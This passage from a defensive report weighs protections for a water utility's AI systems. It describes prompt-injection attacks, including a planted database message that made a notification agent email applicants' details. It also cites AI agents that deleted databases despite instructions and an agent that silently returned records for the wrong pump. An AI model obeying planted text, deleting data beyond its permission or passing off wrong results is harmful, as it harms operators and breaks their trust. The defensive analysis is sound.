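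The software received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that an outsider emailing the water utility would lack. But an attacker can rehearse on their own copy of a publicly available filter. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which the attacker refines a web page against one agent and then uses it unchanged on another. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A filter is easy to add and worth having, as long as nobody uses it to justify giving the assistant more access.

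### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A design called CaMeL divides an assistant into two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot operate any tools. Suppose a technician asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's email and save the summary in the maintenance schedule. The planning model writes a program that fetches the email, has it summarised and saves the result. If the email contains an instruction to send out a network diagram, only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it cannot send anything.

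The design can fail when several agents work together. The first agent treats the email as untrusted but may include the summary in its instructions to a second agent, which then mistakes the planted order for part of its user's request. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by hiding a message in a database. The message made a notification agent email job applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

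Each of five models faced 949 attacks. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% succeeded. Protecting each agent separately reduced this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. For GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL cut the success rate from 36.1% to zero, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's result is more likely to hold up, because its planner never reads the attacker's text and so cannot be persuaded by it.

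An attacker could still corrupt the summary or influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the plan were to reply to any address given in the email, the attacker could supply that address. CaMeL can enforce rules about which data may go to whom, but Peters-Gill and colleagues switched those rules off for their tests.

CaMeL also makes assistants less capable because the planner has to foresee every step. In tests on industrial equipment data, an agent that could not find the requested records sometimes returned those of a nearby asset or period, and the program continued with them. At the utility, a technician could get the history of the wrong pump. The strongest models lost less capability. A small utility would have to wait for a supplier to build such a design into a product.

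### Canaries in keys and documents

A canary detects theft but does not prevent it. The utility could put a fake cloud key, like those Dragos used, in its document store and request an alert if anyone tried to use the key. A thief who wanted only diagrams might ignore it.

In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) hide an identifier in the text of a document. One version alters spaces, inserts invisible characters and swaps letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets. Another generates a decoy document whose choice of words encodes the identifier. If someone submits the document to an AI service, a filter there recognises the identifier and can block the request.

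The identifiers in both versions survived copying, pasting and routine clean-up almost every time. Those in the decoys also survived deliberate removal of unusual characters in 97% of cases, but those in the other version did not. Neither set survived paraphrasing by an AI model. Marking 500 existing documents takes less than half a second. The filter raised no false alarms in 800 checks.

Raz and colleagues also tried the method on ransomware that uses a language model to identify valuable files. In a folder of 288 files, two of them canaries, the filter stopped the ransomware before it encrypted anything. However, the researchers controlled the connection to the model. In practice, the AI provider would have to run the filter. Although the utility can already plant a fake key, it cannot force the provider to look for its hidden identifiers. Criminals could also avoid the filter by using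 their own model.

### Offline copies and restoration drills

An offline backup is a copy that nobody can reach with a network login, such as a drive in a locked cabinet. For the pump model, it should hold the readings and repair records, the training code, the settings used to rescale readings, and the model's parameters. The utility can leave out the assistant's search index because it is replaceable.

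PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because it stored them together. The utility should store its backups separately and keep copies from several dates. Intruders may spend months in a network before they strike, as they did at the Polish heating plant, so a single recent copy might contain their changes. The utility would need to buy a few drives, and it should encrypt them and store the key elsewhere.

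A restoration drill tests whether the backup copy of a model works. Staff load the copy onto a spare machine, time the process and run the restored model on 100 old readings for which they saved the original failure estimates. If the new estimates match, the parameters and rescaling settings are intact. Common reasons for failure are probably mundane, such as a missing software licence or a password that only a former employee knew.

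### Restoring compared with retraining

All the figures in this estimate are invented. The model prevents half of the 20 pump failures the utility would otherwise have each year. Each prevented failure saves $60,000, so going without predictions costs the utility $600,000 a year, or about $1,640 a day.

| After the attack | Time without the model | Staff and computing | Extra pump failures | Total |
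|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything from an offline copy | 3 days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Retrain on readings that survived | 4 weeks | $40,000 | $46,000 | $86,000 |
| Collect new readings, then retrain | 3 years | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,000,000 |

Saving the readings and repair records provides most of the benefit, reducing the loss from $2 million to $86,000. Saving a copy of the model reduces it by another $76,000. The utility should copy the data first, but it has little reason to leave out the model because the file is small.

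If the chance of losing everything is 1% a year, a backup that always worked would save $19,900 a year on average, and one that restored properly four times in five would save about $15,900. Regular drills that raised that rate to 19 times in 20 would be worth about $3,000 a year, which might pay for two staff to spend a few days on them. The estimate depends heavily on how many failures the model prevents. A utility whose model prevented one failure a year could reasonably accept a slower recovery.

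### Delete rights and manual fallback

The simplest way to stop an agent from deleting records is to give it an account that cannot delete them. The Replit deletion showed that an instruction alone is not enough, so the database itself has to block deletions. It also has to keep old versions, because an agent that can edit a record can destroy it by overwriting it. The drawback is that a person must carry out legitimate deletions.

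Manual fallback means being able to do the work without the AI system. The best evidence that local operation limits the harm is that the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating electricity after their operators lost remote control. If the water utility went back to scheduled inspections, visiting each of its 40 stations for two hours every month would take 960 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. The utility needs a written schedule and staff who can still recognize a failing pump by its sound, a skill that may be harder to keep if the model does the job for years.

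### A ranking for the water utility

This ranking is a judgement based on the strength of the evidence and on what a utility with two IT staff could manage. A hospital that trains models on patient records would have reason to rank differential privacy much higher.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Cost to the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate passwords, a second login check, narrow access tokens | A password stopped wiping at some Polish sites | Low |
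| 2 | Offline copies and restoration drills | Organisations have recovered from backups | Low |
| 3 | Keeping diagrams and passwords out of AI systems | Follows from how the systems work | Very low |
| 4 | No delete rights for agents | Agents with such rights destroyed databases | Very low |
| 5 | Manual inspection schedule | Polish farms ran without remote control | Low until needed |
| 6 | Encryption of disks and connections | Well established, but no help against a stolen login | Very low |
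| 7 | Permission checks and query limits | Reasoning and arithmetic | Low if the supplier offers them |
| 8 | Restricted outbound connections | Reasoning; EchoLeak got round one approved list | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Canary keys | Detected three breaches at AI providers | Very low |
| 10 | Confidential computing | Low measured cost; broken by physical attacks | Low at a large cloud company |
| 11 | CaMeL or a similar design | Strong results against fixed attacks | High until suppliers offer it |
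| 12 | Prompt-injection filters | Adaptive attackers usually succeed | Low |
| 13 | Local hosting | Reasoning only | High |
| 14 | Differential privacy, synthetic data, secure aggregation | Mixed results; the pumping schedule can still leak | High |

Filters cost less than CaMeL but rank below it because the utility could easily rely on them too much. Canary keys rank lower than they otherwise would because they don't prevent theft.

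None of the experiments on differential privacy, synthetic data, secure aggregation, confidential computing, CaMeL, prompt-injection filters or hidden document identifiers were run on an infrastructure operator's live system. The London electricity study came closest, but it used old trial data on the researchers' own computers. No one has published a test of permission checks, query limits or outbound restrictions on an operator's AI assistant, or a timed drill in which an operator restored a lost model. The passwords and local controls in Poland faced a real attack, but the systems they protected were not AI.
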